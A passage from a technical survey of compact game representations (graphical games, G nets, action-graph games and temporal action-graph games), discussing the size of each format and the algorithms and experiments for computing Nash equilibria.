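The house-painting tables can be written down exactly because their 1s form a few line segments. Kearns and colleagues prove that in any two-action game on a tree, the 1s form a finite number of rectangles, counting segments and points as thin rectangles. This is because players randomise only when indifferent, and the difference between a player's two payoffs is linear in each neighbour's strategy. One rectangle from each incoming table produces at most two rectangles in the outgoing table. But the number of combinations of incoming rectangles multiplies wherever branches meet, and the bound for n players is 3ⁿ. The exact version of TreeNash therefore finds all equilibria but may take exponential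 time.

Later in 2001, Littman, Kearns and Singh, in *An Efficient Exact Algorithm for Singly Connected Graphical Games*, claimed to find a single exact equilibrium in polynomial time. Their algorithm discards most of each table and keeps a "breakpoint policy", which gives one value of v for each w except at a few breakpoints, where V may play anything between the values on either side. Victor's table already has this form, with breakpoints at w = 1/4 and w = 3/4. Littman and colleagues argued that each player adds at most two breakpoints to those in the incoming policies, so no policy has more than 2n.

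The algorithm's output is not always a Nash equilibrium, as Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg (2006) showed in *Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games on Trees Revisited*. The gap in Littman and colleagues' proof seems to be at the breakpoints. They show that the values on either side of a breakpoint are compatible with an equilibrium upstream, but they don't show this for the values in between, one of which the next player may need. Kearns acknowledged the error in 2007.

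Elkind and colleagues went back to keeping all the rectangles, and proved that this is fast if the graph is a path. Each player on a path has at most one upstream neighbour, so there are no branches to combine. Elkind, Goldberg and Goldberg explain in *Computing Good Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* that each step along the path adds at most two new endpoints to the intervals that define the rectangles. The number of rectangles therefore stays polynomial, and the algorithm finds all equilibria in quadratic time. Elkind and colleagues extend the method to any graph in which no player has more than two neighbours, including cycles, and it still runs in polynomial time.

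On other trees their algorithm can take exponential time, even if every player has few neighbours. They prove that the same is true of any two-pass algorithm of the same type. (Kearns describes the result as showing that no two-pass algorithm can compute an exact equilibrium, which is a stronger claim than theirs.) The proof does not settle whether some other kind of algorithm could be fast, and Kearns still listed that as an open problem in 2007.

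Since the tables represent all equilibria, one can also look for a good one. The grid version of TreeNash can approximately maximise the total payoff, one chosen player's payoff or the payoff of the worst-off player. Finding the exact optimum is harder. Elkind and colleagues construct a game on a three-player path with whole-number payoffs, whose equilibria are the strategies (u, 1/2, (u + 1)/(u + 2)) for every u from 0 to 1. The total payoff is

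(3 − u)(u + 1)/(u + 2) + 1/2

which is highest at u = √5 − 2, or about 0.236. The game has plenty of equilibria with rational probabilities, but the best one is irrational. For this reason they settle for an exact equilibrium whose total payoff is within ε of the best. They prefer this to an ε-equilibrium because some players may care about small gains, and because an ε-equilibrium can promise a higher total payoff than any exact equilibrium delivers.

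### Graphs with cycles

TreeNash depends on which of a player's neighbours is closer to the root, and this is not well defined in a graph with cycles. One solution is to merge players into groups until the graph of groups is a tree. A group's actions are all the combinations of its members' actions, so the running time grows exponentially with the size of the largest group.

Ortiz and Kearns, in *Nash Propagation for Loopy Graphical Games*, introduced NashProp, an alternative that works on the original graph. Each player computes a separate table for every neighbour, treating that neighbour as downstream and the rest as upstream. All entries start at 1, and in each round the players change an entry to 0 if it no longer has a witness. Entries never change back, so the tables eventually settle. This process never eliminates an equilibrium, because the equilibrium strategies always serve as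 witnesses for one another. On a grid, this phase takes polynomial time for a given neighbourhood size.

On a graph with cycles, however, the remaining 1s may be inconsistent with each other. For example, one entry may have a witness in which a player paints red with probability 0.3, while another entry requires the same player to use 0.7. NashProp therefore has a second phase, which assigns strategies to one neighbourhood at a time and backtracks when it cannot extend the assignment. This search can take exponential time.

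Ortiz and Kearns tested NashProp on cycles, grids and other graphs with 5 to 100 players. In one game on a three-by-three grid, the first phase alone identified the only equilibrium after eight rounds. On grids and cycles with extra links, both phases usually finished in under a dozen rounds, even with 100 players. Only 3% of the 3,000 runs failed, although the program did not include backtracking. The equilibria were approximate, however. For most types of graph, Ortiz and Kearns used a step of 0.2, which leaves six possible strategies, and accepted results in which players could gain up to 0.2 by switching strategies, on a payoff scale from 0 to 1.

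Pure equilibria are easier to handle because each player has a finite number of strategies to check. *Pure Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games of Bounded Width Revisited* credits Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello, and also Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, with an algorithm that finds a pure equilibrium if there is one. Its running time is α^((Δ+1)tw) times a polynomial in the size of the game, where α is the number of actions and Δ is the largest number of other players who affect anyone's payoff. The treewidth tw measures how far the graph is from being a tree, which has treewidth 1. With two actions, Δ = 3 and a treewidth of 2, the exponential factor is only 2⁸ = 256.

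### What the graph leaves out

A graphical game has no chance moves, no order of play and no observations. One can still represent the job market example by treating whole strategies as actions. The worker and the hiring system then become two vertices joined by an edge, with the payoff tables of the induced normal form. The graph does not show that the worker's temperament is random, that the worker moves first, or that the system sees the worker's education but not their temperament.

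The same conversion works much worse for Koller and Milch's Road game, in which landowners see the two plots just north of their own. What an owner's northern neighbour builds depends on what that neighbour saw, which depends on the strategies of owners further north. An owner's expected payoff can depend on the strategies of everyone to the north, so the graph becomes dense. Most owners also have 3²⁷ pure strategies. The MAID avoids both problems because it represents buildings and observations as separate variables.

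Even when everyone moves at once, an edge does not show why one player matters to another. Suppose a player and their ten neighbours each vote yes or no, and the player cares only about their own vote and how many neighbours vote yes. That makes 2 × 11 = 22 different cases, but the player's table has 2¹¹ = 2,048 entries. Similarly, the ice cream vendors from the beach example need an edge between every pair who might set up near each other.

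Symmetric games have interchangeable players and anonymous payoffs, which can depend on how many players choose each action but not on who they are. A player who switches actions changes these counts, so unless the counts don't affect payoffs, the graph is complete, with an edge between every pair of players. The tables are then as large as the normal form, even for the ten-player game that fits in 165 numbers.

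## Game networks: separate arcs for probability and for utility

A game network, or G net, represents chance moves, the order of play and observations, all of which a graphical game leaves out. Like a MAID, it has one node per variable, and each decision belongs to a player. Unlike a MAID, it has two kinds of arc and no utility nodes. Directed probability arcs work like the arrows of a MAID, so the arcs into a decision show what the player observes. Undirected utility arcs, drawn separately for each player, join two variables if the importance of one to that player depends on the value of the other.

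La Mura developed G nets from a format for a single decision-maker. La Mura and Shoham designed that format to make utility behave like probability, and described it in *Expected Utility Networks* (2013), first presented in 1999. All the arcs in that format are undirected. In G nets, La Mura made the probability arcs directed so that the network could show what causes what.

### Utility potentials and independence

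The modeller first picks an arbitrary reference value for each variable. The utility potential of a variable or group of variables A is the ratio

w(a | rest) = u(a, rest) / u(a⁰, rest)

where a⁰ is A's reference value. It shows how many times better the outcome gets if A moves from a⁰ to *a* while everything else stays the same. The ratio makes sense only if all utilities are positive, so one may first have to add a constant to a player's payoffs.

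When all the variables are divided into three groups, A, B and C, A is u-independent of B given C if A's potential depends on the values in C but not on those in B. This relation is symmetric because u(a, b)/u(a⁰, b) = u(a, b⁰)/u(a⁰, b⁰) can be rearranged as u(a, b)/u(a, b⁰) = u(a⁰, b)/u(a⁰, b⁰). An undirected arc is therefore enough to record it. La Mura and Shoham prove that every positive utility function has a graph in which C separates A from B exactly when A is u-independent of B given C.

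La Mura and Shoham illustrate potentials with a second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. For a bidder who values the good at v, winning at price m has a potential of (1 + v)/(1 + m), and losing has a potential of 1. Raising the bid matters only if it overtakes the rival's bid c, and helps only if (1 + v)/(1 + c) is greater than 1, that is, if c is below v. The best bid is therefore v. They model only one of the bidders, which is enough here because v is the best bid whatever the rival does.

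A and B are strategically independent given C if they are both u-independent and probabilistically independent given C. Within each case of C, the expected utility is then a product of one factor for A and one for B:

(Σₐ f(a) p(a)) × (Σ_b g(b) p(b))

Since both factors are positive, one can maximise each separately. La Mura and Shoham point out that two simpler agents, one in charge of A and the other of B, would do as well as a single agent in charge of both.

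### Beer or quiche

La Mura demonstrates G nets on a standard game. The first player is either strong or weak and knows which. He orders beer or quiche in a pub. A bully sees the order but not the player's type, then decides whether to start a fight. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche. Both types would rather not fight, and weak types feel this more strongly. The bully wants to fight only a weak opponent.

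The probability arcs run from type to meal and from meal to fight. The first player has utility arcs between type and meal and between type and fight. He has none between meal and fight, because La Mura assumes that his taste in food does not depend on whether he will have to fight. The bully has one utility arc, between type and fight.

La Mura counts 8 payoff parameters for the G net and 16 for the game tree, which has eight leaves with two payoffs each. The 8 parameters are the potentials that are not set to 1 by convention. The first player needs one for his type, two for the meal (one per type) and two for the fight, and the bully needs one for the type and two for the fight. The comparison slightly favors the G net, which sets each player's utility at the reference point to 1. With the same convention, the tree would need 14 numbers.

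The G net saves space here, but no two decisions are strategically independent. What the first player eats affects what the bully believes about him, and therefore whether the bully fights, even though the bully does not care about the meal itself.

Any game can be represented as a G net. La Mura proves this by converting the game to normal form and giving each player one node, whose values are all of that player's strategies. The resulting G net can be exponentially larger than the game tree, so the proof does not support La Mura's more general claim that G nets are more compact than trees.

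G nets are more flexible than MAIDs in one respect. La Mura notes that different players could control the same node in different circumstances. In the earlier game where the first move selects one of 20 people to make a yes-or-no decision, a G net could replace the naive MAID's 20 decision variables with a single node that belongs to whoever was selected, leaving only 40 outcomes.

### Sums and products

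Because a MAID adds up an agent's utility variables, it can show that two variables contribute separately to a sum, while a G net can show that they contribute separately to a product. The difference matters even in the beer and quiche game. The table gives two possible sets of payoffs for a strong first player:

| Outcome | Textbook payoffs | Multiplicative payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Beer, no fight | 3 | 6 |
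| Quiche, no fight | 2 | 3 |
| Beer, fight | 1 | 2 |
| Quiche, fight | 0 | 1 |

In the textbook version, the first player gets 1 for the preferred meal and 2 for avoiding a fight. A MAID can store these payoffs in two utility variables, one with four entries for type and meal and one with two entries for the fight.

A G net cannot use this structure. For meal and fight to be u-independent, some constant *a* would have to satisfy

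(3 + a)(0 + a) = (2 + a)(1 + a)

The left side is a² + 3a and the right side is a² + 3a + 2, so no constant works. Multiplying all the payoffs by a positive number does not help either. The G net needs a utility arc between meal and fight, and the first player then has seven potentials, as many as he would have without any structure.

The multiplicative payoffs are the reverse case. Beer doubles the payoff and avoiding a fight triples it, so meal and fight are u-independent. But beer adds 3 if there is no fight and only 1 if there is, so the payoffs are not a sum of one term for the meal and one for the fight, and a MAID needs a utility variable that depends on both. La Mura and Shoham use the same numbers, except that they add 1 to the textbook payoffs, in a health and wealth example that compares notions of independence.

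Saying that someone prefers beer "whether or not there is a fight" fits both columns, because it only means that the preference never reverses. For two yes-or-no features that a player always likes, the payoffs can be made multiplicative by adding a constant exactly when having both features is worth more than the two separate gains combined. La Mura and Shoham consider ratios easy to elicit because people only have to compare orders of magnitude. But these ratios depend on where zero is, so adding a constant to every payoff can destroy u-independence without changing any choice.

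One need not choose between sums and products once and for all. Leonelli, Riccomagno and Smith (2016), in *A symbolic algebra for the computation of expected utilities*, use influence diagrams that allow both. With two components U₁ and U₂, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, the total utility is

U = k₁U₁ + k₂U₂ + h k₁k₂U₁U₂

Setting h = 0 gives a sum. If we rescale the multiplicative payoffs in the table to run from 0 to 1, the weights are 0.2 for the meal and 0.4 for avoiding a fight, and h = 5. A MAID could combine its utility variables in the same way, but computing expected payoffs would then require the joint probabilities of all the variables in each product.

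### Following a path to an equilibrium

La Mura's method for finding one equilibrium starts with a rule for updating probabilities. At each decision, and for each thing the player may have observed, the rule multiplies the probability of an action by its expected utility relative to the player's average:

v(x) = p(x) × u(x) / ū

The rule leaves every Nash equilibrium unchanged, because every action a player uses in equilibrium has the average payoff. Unfortunately, it also leaves some strategies that are not equilibria unchanged, since an action with probability 0 stays at 0 however good it is.

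To avoid these, La Mura mixes in a uniform distribution and looks for probabilities that satisfy

p(x) = ε/S + (1 − ε) v(x)

where S is the number of available actions. At ε = 1 the only solution is to choose every action with equal probability. The method then lowers ε gradually to 0 and follows the solution as it changes. For example, if a single player chooses between options worth 2 and 1, the probability of the better option is 0.5 at ε = 1, 0.64 at ε = 0.5 and 0.91 at ε = 0.1, and it approaches 1.

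La Mura proves that the limit is always a Nash equilibrium, and calls the equilibrium at the end of the path the "first equilibrium". For all but exceptional payoffs, there is a single well-behaved path, which standard numerical software can follow. In the exceptional cases, a slight random change to the payoffs produces such a path.

The first equilibrium depends on the constants added to make the payoffs positive, although La Mura says that the payoffs of the game determine it uniquely. Suppose a couple is choosing between *Lethal Weapon*, the wife's favourite, and *Wondrous Love*, the husband's. If we add 10 to the wife's payoffs and 1 to the husband's, the path ends with both at *Wondrous Love*. If we swap the constants, it ends with both at *Lethal Weapon*. A large constant brings a player's utility ratios close to 1, so that player's probabilities respond later, after the other player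 has moved towards their own favourite. The constants do not change either player's preferences, so there is little reason to regard the first equilibrium as the natural one to play.

To find all the equilibria, La Mura turns the conditions into polynomial equations by multiplying out the denominators. The method starts from a simple system with known solutions, gradually changes it into the game's system, and follows the path of each solution through the complex numbers. It then discards the results that are not equilibria. The number of paths is the product of the degrees of the equations, so 20 equations of degree 3 require 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, paths. The method is guaranteed to find every solution only if the solutions are isolated, and some games, like the house-painting one, have a continuous range of equilibria.

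Strategic independence helps because it splits the equations. In La Mura's example, a single agent controls two strategically independent groups of variables, A and B. The equation for an action *a* is then

p(a) × [Σₐ′ w(a′)p(a′) − w(a)] × [Σ_b w(b)p(b)] = 0

The last factor is always positive, so we can drop it, and the rest involves only A. Two independent groups of ten equations of degree 3 would need 2 × 3¹⁰ paths, or about 118,000.

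Additive payoffs would split these equations just as well. If the utility is f(a) + g(b) and A and B are probabilistically independent, the terms for B cancel, leaving p(a) × [Σₐ′ f(a′)p(a′) − f(a)] = 0. But La Mura's test would not detect this, because A and B are not u-independent.

### One-way dependence

Koller and Milch object that strategic independence divides games too coarsely because it has no direction. A game with two moves is enough to test this. Suppose the wife picks her film first and the husband sees her choice before picking his. Her decision relies on his, but not the reverse, so a MAID lets us find his best reply to each film and then her best choice, which takes three comparisons. In the G net, the two decisions are not strategically independent, so La Mura's method has to follow a path in three unknown probabilities at once.

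The objection is correct about La Mura's test, but the G net contains the missing information. Once the husband has seen his wife's choice, its probability no longer matters to him, so her probabilities do not appear in his equations, and one could solve his equations first and then hers. A directed test like s-reachability could find this order from the probability and utility arcs, but La Mura did not provide one. If the couple choose simultaneously, each decision depends on the other, and the relevance graph has no advantage.

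G nets seem to have had little later use. Blum and colleagues described La Mura's methods as unimplemented when they presented their own path-following algorithms for graphical games and MAIDs. Jiang and colleagues mention G nets alongside graphical games and MAIDs as formats that exploit strict independence, but compare action-graph games only with graphical games. *On Sparse Discretization for Graphical Games* (2014) cites La Mura's paper as presenting a model of a single player's decisions, apparently confusing it with earlier work on expected utility networks.

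*Directed expected utility networks* (Leonelli and Smith, 2016) is a successor to that earlier work. It combines probability and utility arcs in a format for a single decision-maker, which Leonelli and Smith apply to household food security. They criticise La Mura and Shoham's networks for lacking fast routines to compute expected utilities and for using a non-standard notion of conditional utility. The standard notion measures where an outcome lies between two reference outcomes, so adding a constant to every payoff doesn't change it.

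## Action-graph games: payoffs that depend on the action chosen

Graphical games, MAIDs and game networks have compact payoffs mainly when some players never affect others. They therefore help little in the earlier beach example, where any two ice cream vendors might end up side by side. *Computing Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Bhat and Leyton-Brown, 2012; first presented in 2004) represents such games with a graph whose nodes are actions instead of players or variables.

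### Tokens on a graph

Jiang and colleagues describe an action-graph game (AGG) as a kind of board game. Each player has one token, and all the players place their tokens at the same moment, each on one of the nodes open to them. Several players may be able to use the same node. An arrow from one node to another means that the number of tokens on the first affects the payoff of anyone on the second, and a node can have an arrow to itself. The neighbours of a node α are the nodes with arrows into it, and a player who chooses α receives

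u_α(number of tokens on each neighbour of α)

Tokens on nodes with no arrow to a player's chosen node don't affect that player's payoff, so missing arrows express context-specific independence. The tokens are identical, so shared nodes express anonymity, meaning that payoffs depend on how many players choose a node and not on which players do.

In Jiang and colleagues' version of the beach game, the beach has four spots in a row. Some vendors sell ice cream, some sell strawberries, and some can sell either, but only on the west side. The graph has eight nodes, one for each product at each spot. Vendors lose from rivals who sell the same product at the same spot or an adjacent one, and gain from nearby vendors of the other product. The node for ice cream at the first spot therefore has four neighbours, which are the nodes for both products at the first two spots, including itself, while the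 node for ice cream at the second spot has six.

In one set of payoffs, a rival with the same product lowers a vendor's payoff by 1 at the same spot and by 0.6 at an adjacent one, while a vendor of the other product raises it by 0.8 at the same spot and by 0.48 at an adjacent one. If an ice cream vendor at the first spot has one ice cream rival there and two strawberry vendors next door, these three change the vendor's payoff by −1 + 2 × 0.48 = −0.04. Vendors at the third and fourth spots have no effect on that payoff, even though the game has no strict independence.

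Auctions for advertising slots also lack strict independence, because any bidder can outbid any other. A graphical game of such an auction is therefore as large as the normal form, so *Computational Analysis of Perfect-Information Position Auctions* (2014) uses AGGs instead.

Everyone who chooses a node has the same payoff function. The couple choosing between two films therefore can't share a node for *Lethal Weapon*, because the wife values it more than the husband does. Their game needs four nodes, one for each person and film. Any simultaneous game can be written as an AGG in this way, by giving each player separate nodes and drawing arrows between the nodes of different players. A game without any structure, however, takes exactly as many payoff numbers as its normal form.

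### How large an AGG gets

To specify an AGG, one has to list a payoff for every combination of counts that can occur on a node's neighbours. Suppose a node has I neighbours. The other n − 1 players divide themselves among those neighbours and "elsewhere", which makes I + 1 groups. The number of ways to do this is (n − 1 + I)!/((n − 1)! I!). If there are |A| nodes and none has more than I neighbours, the AGG therefore needs at most

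|A| × (n − 1 + I)! / ((n − 1)! I!)

payoff numbers. With six ice cream vendors, six strawberry vendors and four who can sell either, the bound is 8 × 54,264 = 434,112. If each vendor has four options, the normal form needs 16 × 4¹⁶, or about 69 billion.

If I stays fixed while the number of players grows, the bound grows roughly as |A| × nᴵ, which is polynomial in n. In the beach example, new vendors add tokens but no nodes or arrows. Doubling the number of vendors multiplies the bound by about 43 and the size of the normal form by more than 8 billion.

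The bound can be loose. In the earlier game with ten interchangeable players and three actions, every node is a neighbour of every other, so no player can choose an action outside a node's neighbourhood. The formula allows for that case and gives 660 numbers, but 165 are enough. A small number of neighbours is still essential, because the AGG grows exponentially if every action affects every other and the number of actions grows with the number of players.

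### Function nodes

Jiang and colleagues illustrate this problem with coffee shops. Each of n players opens a shop in one of the B blocks of a city grid or stays out of the market. An owner's payoff depends on the number of shops in the same block, the number in the surrounding blocks and the number elsewhere. Since shops in every block matter, each block's node has B neighbours. For ten players on a 5 × 5 grid, the basic AGG needs about 1.3 billion numbers. Most of these are repetitions, because the payoff doesn't depend on which of the distant blocks the other shops are in.

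A function node removes the repetition. No player can choose it. Instead, it takes a value computed from the counts on its own neighbours, and other nodes can use that value as if it were a count. In the coffee shop game, each block gets one function node that adds up the shops in the surrounding blocks and another that adds up the shops in all the remaining ones. The block's own node then has three neighbours: itself and the two function nodes. The other n − 1 players can divide among these three groups and "out of the market" in n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6 ways, so the payoffs for opening a shop take

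B × n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6

numbers. For ten players and 25 blocks, this is 5,500, compared with 10 × 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁵, in normal form.

Function nodes can compute quantities other than sums. In another of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a player's payoff depends only on whether the number of tokens on neighbouring nodes is odd or even, so a function node that computes this reduces each payoff table to two entries. In an auction, a function node can compute the highest bid.

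Function nodes also help when players have different tastes. If fifty people choose among several films and each values them differently, each person needs their own node for each film. Without function nodes, the payoff tables would have to distinguish who went to which film. Adding a function node for each film that counts its audience restores anonymity, because payoffs then depend on how many other people chose a film and not on who they were.

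The saving depends on the functions being simple. A sum takes almost no space to describe, but an arbitrary function may need a table as large as the payoff table it was meant to shrink. A function with a huge number of possible values doesn't help either, since the payoff table needs an entry for each value.

### Additive payoffs and congestion games

Some payoffs depend on many counts but are sums of simple pieces. Jiang and colleagues let a node store such a payoff as a list of weights:

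u_α = Σₘ λₘ c(m)

Here m runs over the neighbours of α, c(m) is the count or function value at m, and λₘ is its weight. The node needs one number per neighbour instead of one for every combination of counts. The terms c(m) can themselves be complicated, because the neighbours can be function nodes.

This covers congestion games, such as drivers choosing routes. A driver's cost is the sum of K_j(n_j) over the roads j on the chosen route, where n_j is the number of drivers using road j. The AGG has a node for each route a driver can choose and two function nodes for each road. The first counts the drivers on the road, and the second converts the count into the cost K_j(n_j). Each route's payoff is the sum of its roads' costs, each weighted by −1.

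For a route of five roads used by up to 20 drivers, a full table could need 20⁵, or 3.2 million, entries. The additive version needs 5 × 20 = 100 costs, which other routes over the same roads can share. The whole AGG is about as large as the original congestion game. Games made up of separate two-player games, like the firm that bargains with nine others, can also be written in this format without becoming larger.

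Congestion games have a useful property that AGGs in general lack: players who keep switching to better routes always end up at a pure equilibrium. To see why, add up the following quantity over all the roads:

Φ = Σⱼ [K_j(1) + K_j(2) + … + K_j(n_j)]

A driver who leaves a road lowers Φ by the cost that driver was paying there, and one who joins a road raises Φ by the cost of using it. Any switch that saves the driver money therefore lowers Φ by the same amount. There are only finitely many combinations of routes, so the switching has to stop, and it can stop only when nobody can gain by changing routes. However, Jiang cites a 2004 result by Fabrikant and colleagues that the number of switches can be exponential.

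AGGs are more general and lack this guarantee, but they can also be the more compact format for games that have the property. Suppose drivers also care about the route as a whole, for example because only one combination of roads passes both the school and the office. An AGG needs one extra function node per driver to represent this. Jiang and colleagues point out that an equivalent congestion game exists, but the standard construction needs exponentially many resources.

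### Computing expected payoffs

In the coffee shop game with ten players and 25 blocks, the expected payoff of an action is an average over 26⁹, or about 5.4 trillion, combinations of the other players' actions. Jiang and colleagues avoid going through them one by one. In a basic AGG, their algorithm computes the expected payoff of choosing node α as follows:

1. Merge all the nodes that are not neighbours of α into a single node, "elsewhere". For each other player, add up the probabilities of the merged actions.
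2. Start with no other players on the board, so that every count is zero with probability 1 (apart from α's own count, if α is its own neighbour).
3. Add one player. For each combination of counts so far and each node the player might choose, multiply the two probabilities and add the result to the probability of the new combination.
4. Repeat until all the players are on the board.
5. Multiply the probability of each final combination by its payoff, and add up the results.

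Suppose a vendor is considering a spot where customers will buy 12 ice creams, shared equally among the vendors there. Three rivals choose the spot with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.4. Only the number of rivals at the spot matters, so the algorithm merges all the other spots and adds the rivals one at a time:

| Rivals at the spot | After the first | After the second | After the third | Vendor's payoff |
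|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 12 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.46 | 6 |
| 2 | – | 0.1 | 0.26 | 4 |
| 3 | – | – | 0.04 | 3 |

For example, the probability of exactly one rival after the second step is 0.5, the sum of the probability that only the first came (0.5 × 0.8) and the probability that only the second came (0.5 × 0.2). The vendor's expected payoff is 0.24 × 12 + 0.46 × 6 + 0.26 × 4 + 0.04 × 3 = 6.8.

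Even with merged nodes, the number of combinations still grows exponentially with the number of players. In the coffee shop game, each of the nine other players has four relevant choices, which gives 4⁹ = 262,144 combinations. Bhat and Leyton-Brown's original method for arbitrary mixed strategies was exponential in the number of players for this reason. Adding players one at a time avoids this growth because they randomise independently and only the counts matter. The algorithm doesn't need to record which player made which choice, and never has to store more than 220 combinations of counts. In a basic AGG, its running time is always polynomial in the size of the representation.

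An even faster method works when all the players use the same mixed strategy. Every assignment of actions to players that produces a given set of counts is then equally likely, so the probability of those counts is the probability of one such assignment multiplied by the number of such assignments.

Function nodes complicate the procedure, because the algorithm has to update their values each time it adds a player. For a sum, parity or the highest bid, it can combine the value so far with the new player's contribution. For other functions, Jiang and colleagues turn the calculation into a query on a Bayesian network, which is fast only if the network is close enough to a tree. Additive payoffs are easier, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so one can calculate each road's expected contribution to the payoff separately.

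### From payoffs to equilibria

Jiang and colleagues use the algorithm inside two existing methods for finding a Nash equilibrium. The Govindan–Wilson method first adds bonuses to the payoffs that are large enough to make one equilibrium obvious, then gradually removes the bonuses and follows the equilibrium as it changes. Each step requires computing how each action's expected payoff changes with each probability in the other players' strategies. Each of these rates of change is an expected payoff with the actions of two players fixed. The other method, simplicial subdivision, divides the space of mixed strategies into small cells and moves from cell to cell until it reaches one that contains an approximate equilibrium. It also computes expected payoffs at each step.

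In both cases, the AGG version follows the same path as the normal-form version, but faster. This makes the two versions directly comparable, but the path is no shorter and can still be exponentially long. *On the Complexity of Nash Equilibria of Action-Graph Games* (Daskalakis, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2008) shows that finding equilibria can remain hard even when the action graph is a tree.

The experiments compared AGGs with standard software for the normal form, on machines with 2 GB of memory. The first test timed the computation of expected payoffs in coffee shop games on a 5 × 5 grid, averaged over 1,000 random sets of mixed strategies. The normal-form program was faster for very small games because it does less bookkeeping, but it ran out of memory beyond five players. The AGG program handled 80 players in about a second per expected payoff. An 80-player game takes about 2 million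 numbers to store as an AGG and 1.2 × 10¹¹⁵ in normal form.

Finding equilibria was much slower. On a 4 × 4 grid with random payoffs, the normal-form version of Govindan–Wilson again stopped at five players, while the AGG version solved games with up to 12 players, usually within the one-day limit. The running time depends heavily on the initial bonuses, so Jiang and colleagues tried ten random sets of bonuses for each game and compared the two programs on each set.

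They also used a game about education in which players choose one of three fields and one of four levels of study, or stop after high school, which makes 13 actions. The payoff is a reward that shrinks as more people make the same choice, minus a fixed cost of study. Neighbouring choices, meaning a related field at the same level or the same field one level up or down, also reduce the reward, but only a tenth as much. For instance, if nobody makes a neighbouring choice, the only person with a PhD in a field earns 10 − 5 = 5, but if a second person gets a PhD in that field, each earns 10/2 − 5 = 0.

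No action in this game has more than five neighbours. With six players, the most the normal-form version of Govindan–Wilson could handle, the AGG version was about 100 times faster. With 16 players, the AGG version took 24 minutes on average. The 20-player game mentioned earlier is also of this kind and is the largest in the paper. Its AGG needs at most 552,552 payoff numbers. It was solved in 14.3 minutes, but that time comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence of how long such games usually take.

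The AGG representation also sped up simplicial subdivision, though on smaller games. On a 4 × 4 grid of coffee shops, the AGG version was about 3 times faster with three players and 30 times faster with four. In symmetric games on random graphs with five actions, it solved most games with up to eight players within a day.

Running time depends on the payoffs as well as the size of the game. Govindan–Wilson found a pure equilibrium for 16 coffee shops on a 4 × 4 grid in 77 seconds when the payoffs followed a simple formula in which other shops reduce an owner's payoff, and nearby shops reduce it more. With random payoffs, 12 shops on the same grid could take most of a day. For the beach game with 16 vendors, it found a pure equilibrium in 9 seconds. More vendors chose the ends of the beach than the middle, because the end spots have fewer neighbours and so less competition.

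### What the action graph leaves out

Like a graphical game, a basic AGG has no order of play, observations or chance variables, unless one treats whole strategies as actions. In Tree Killer, Alice has two options for the poison and a yes-or-no choice about the patio in each of four cases, so she has 2 × 2⁴ = 32 pure strategies, and Bob has four. An AGG with a node for each strategy can need up to 2 × 32 × 4 = 256 payoff numbers, while the MAID needs 14.

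MAIDs have the opposite weakness, because they cannot directly show that a vendor's payoff depends only on the counts at nearby spots. A MAID of the beach game with 16 vendors would have a decision variable for each vendor, and every vendor's payoff table would therefore cover all 4¹⁶ combinations of choices. Jiang's temporal and Bayesian action-graph games are attempts to combine the two kinds of structure.

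## Action graphs for games with time and private information

Jiang uses a tollbooth game to illustrate games that have both the order of moves that MAIDs represent and the anonymous payoffs that AGGs represent. Twenty cars approach a tollbooth with three lanes, in four waves of five. The drivers in each wave choose lanes simultaneously, after seeing how many earlier cars chose each lane. A driver's payoff falls with the number of cars that chose the same lane earlier or at the same time, and later cars don't affect it.

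A basic AGG has no waves or observations. A MAID has both, but in the most direct version each driver has a utility variable whose parents are all the decisions that might affect it. For a driver in the last wave, the parents are all 20 decisions, so the payoff table has 3²⁰ entries, about 3.5 billion. Each of the five last-wave drivers needs such a table. Yet once a driver has picked a lane, the payoff depends on a single number between 1 and 20.

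Replacing the tables with trees that branch only on relevant variables helps less here than in other games. *Putting MAIDs in Context* (Crowley, 2004) recommends such trees for a game in which n contestants vote one another off an island. The payoff tables for the last round have nⁿ⁻¹ entries, a billion for ten contestants, and the trees reduce this to the order of n!, or about 3.6 million. In the tollbooth game, a tree could branch first on the driver's own lane and then on whether each of the other 19 cars is in it. That tree would still have 3 × 2¹⁹, or about 1.6 million, leaves per driver. It captures context-specific independence but not anonymity, because it keeps track of which cars are in the lane.

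### Temporal action-graph games

Jiang, Leyton-Brown and Pfeffer (2009), in *Temporal Action-Graph Games*, extend AGGs to games like this one. A temporal action-graph game (TAGG) is a series of AGGs on the same set of action nodes, in which the tokens stay on the board from one time step to the next. It has four main ingredients:

- Each action node has a count, which is the number of times players have chosen it so far.
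- Each decision belongs to a player and has a time, a set of available actions and an observation set. The observation set can include counts from the previous time step, earlier decisions and chance variables.
- Chance variables work as in a MAID, except that their probabilities can depend on counts. For example, a lane might break down with a probability that depends on how many cars have used it.
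- Each action has a payoff function for each time step, and each decision has one or more payoff times. An action can therefore have a short-term cost and a long-term benefit.

At each time step, the players who have a decision observe what is in their observation sets and choose simultaneously. The action counts then go up, any chance variables for that step are resolved, and players receive the payoffs that are due. A player's total payoff is the sum of their payoffs over all time steps.

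In the tollbooth game, the three lanes are the action nodes, and each driver's payoff time is the wave in which they arrive. A driver in wave τ who chooses lane A receives

U_A^τ(number of cars that chose A in waves 1 to τ)

With three lanes, four waves and counts of up to 20, the game needs at most 3 × 4 × 20 = 240 payoff numbers. Leaving out impossible counts, such as 20 cars in a lane after the first wave, reduces this to 150. If every driver's payoff time were the last wave instead, cars that came after a driver would also lower that driver's payoff, and the TAGG would be no larger.

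Observing only counts also makes strategies smaller. The 15 cars in the first three waves can divide among the lanes in 136 ways, so a last-wave driver has 136 cases to plan for. A driver who saw which car went where would have to plan for 3¹⁵, or about 14 million.

A player's observations can also depend on other players' actions. In another of Jiang's examples, two new ice cream vendors set up on a beach each day, and each knows only about earlier stands at or next to the spot where they live. An earlier vendor's choice of spot therefore determines which later vendors know about the stand. The TAGG represents this by including the counts for those nearby spots in each vendor's observation set.

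### The MAID inside a TAGG

Every TAGG can be unrolled into a MAID of the same game, called its induced MAID. The tollbooth's induced MAID has a chance variable for the count in each lane after each wave, 12 in all. The drivers' choices determine the values of these variables, so they involve no real chance. Each driver's payoff depends on their lane and the current counts, so the payoff tables no longer have to cover every combination of other drivers' choices.

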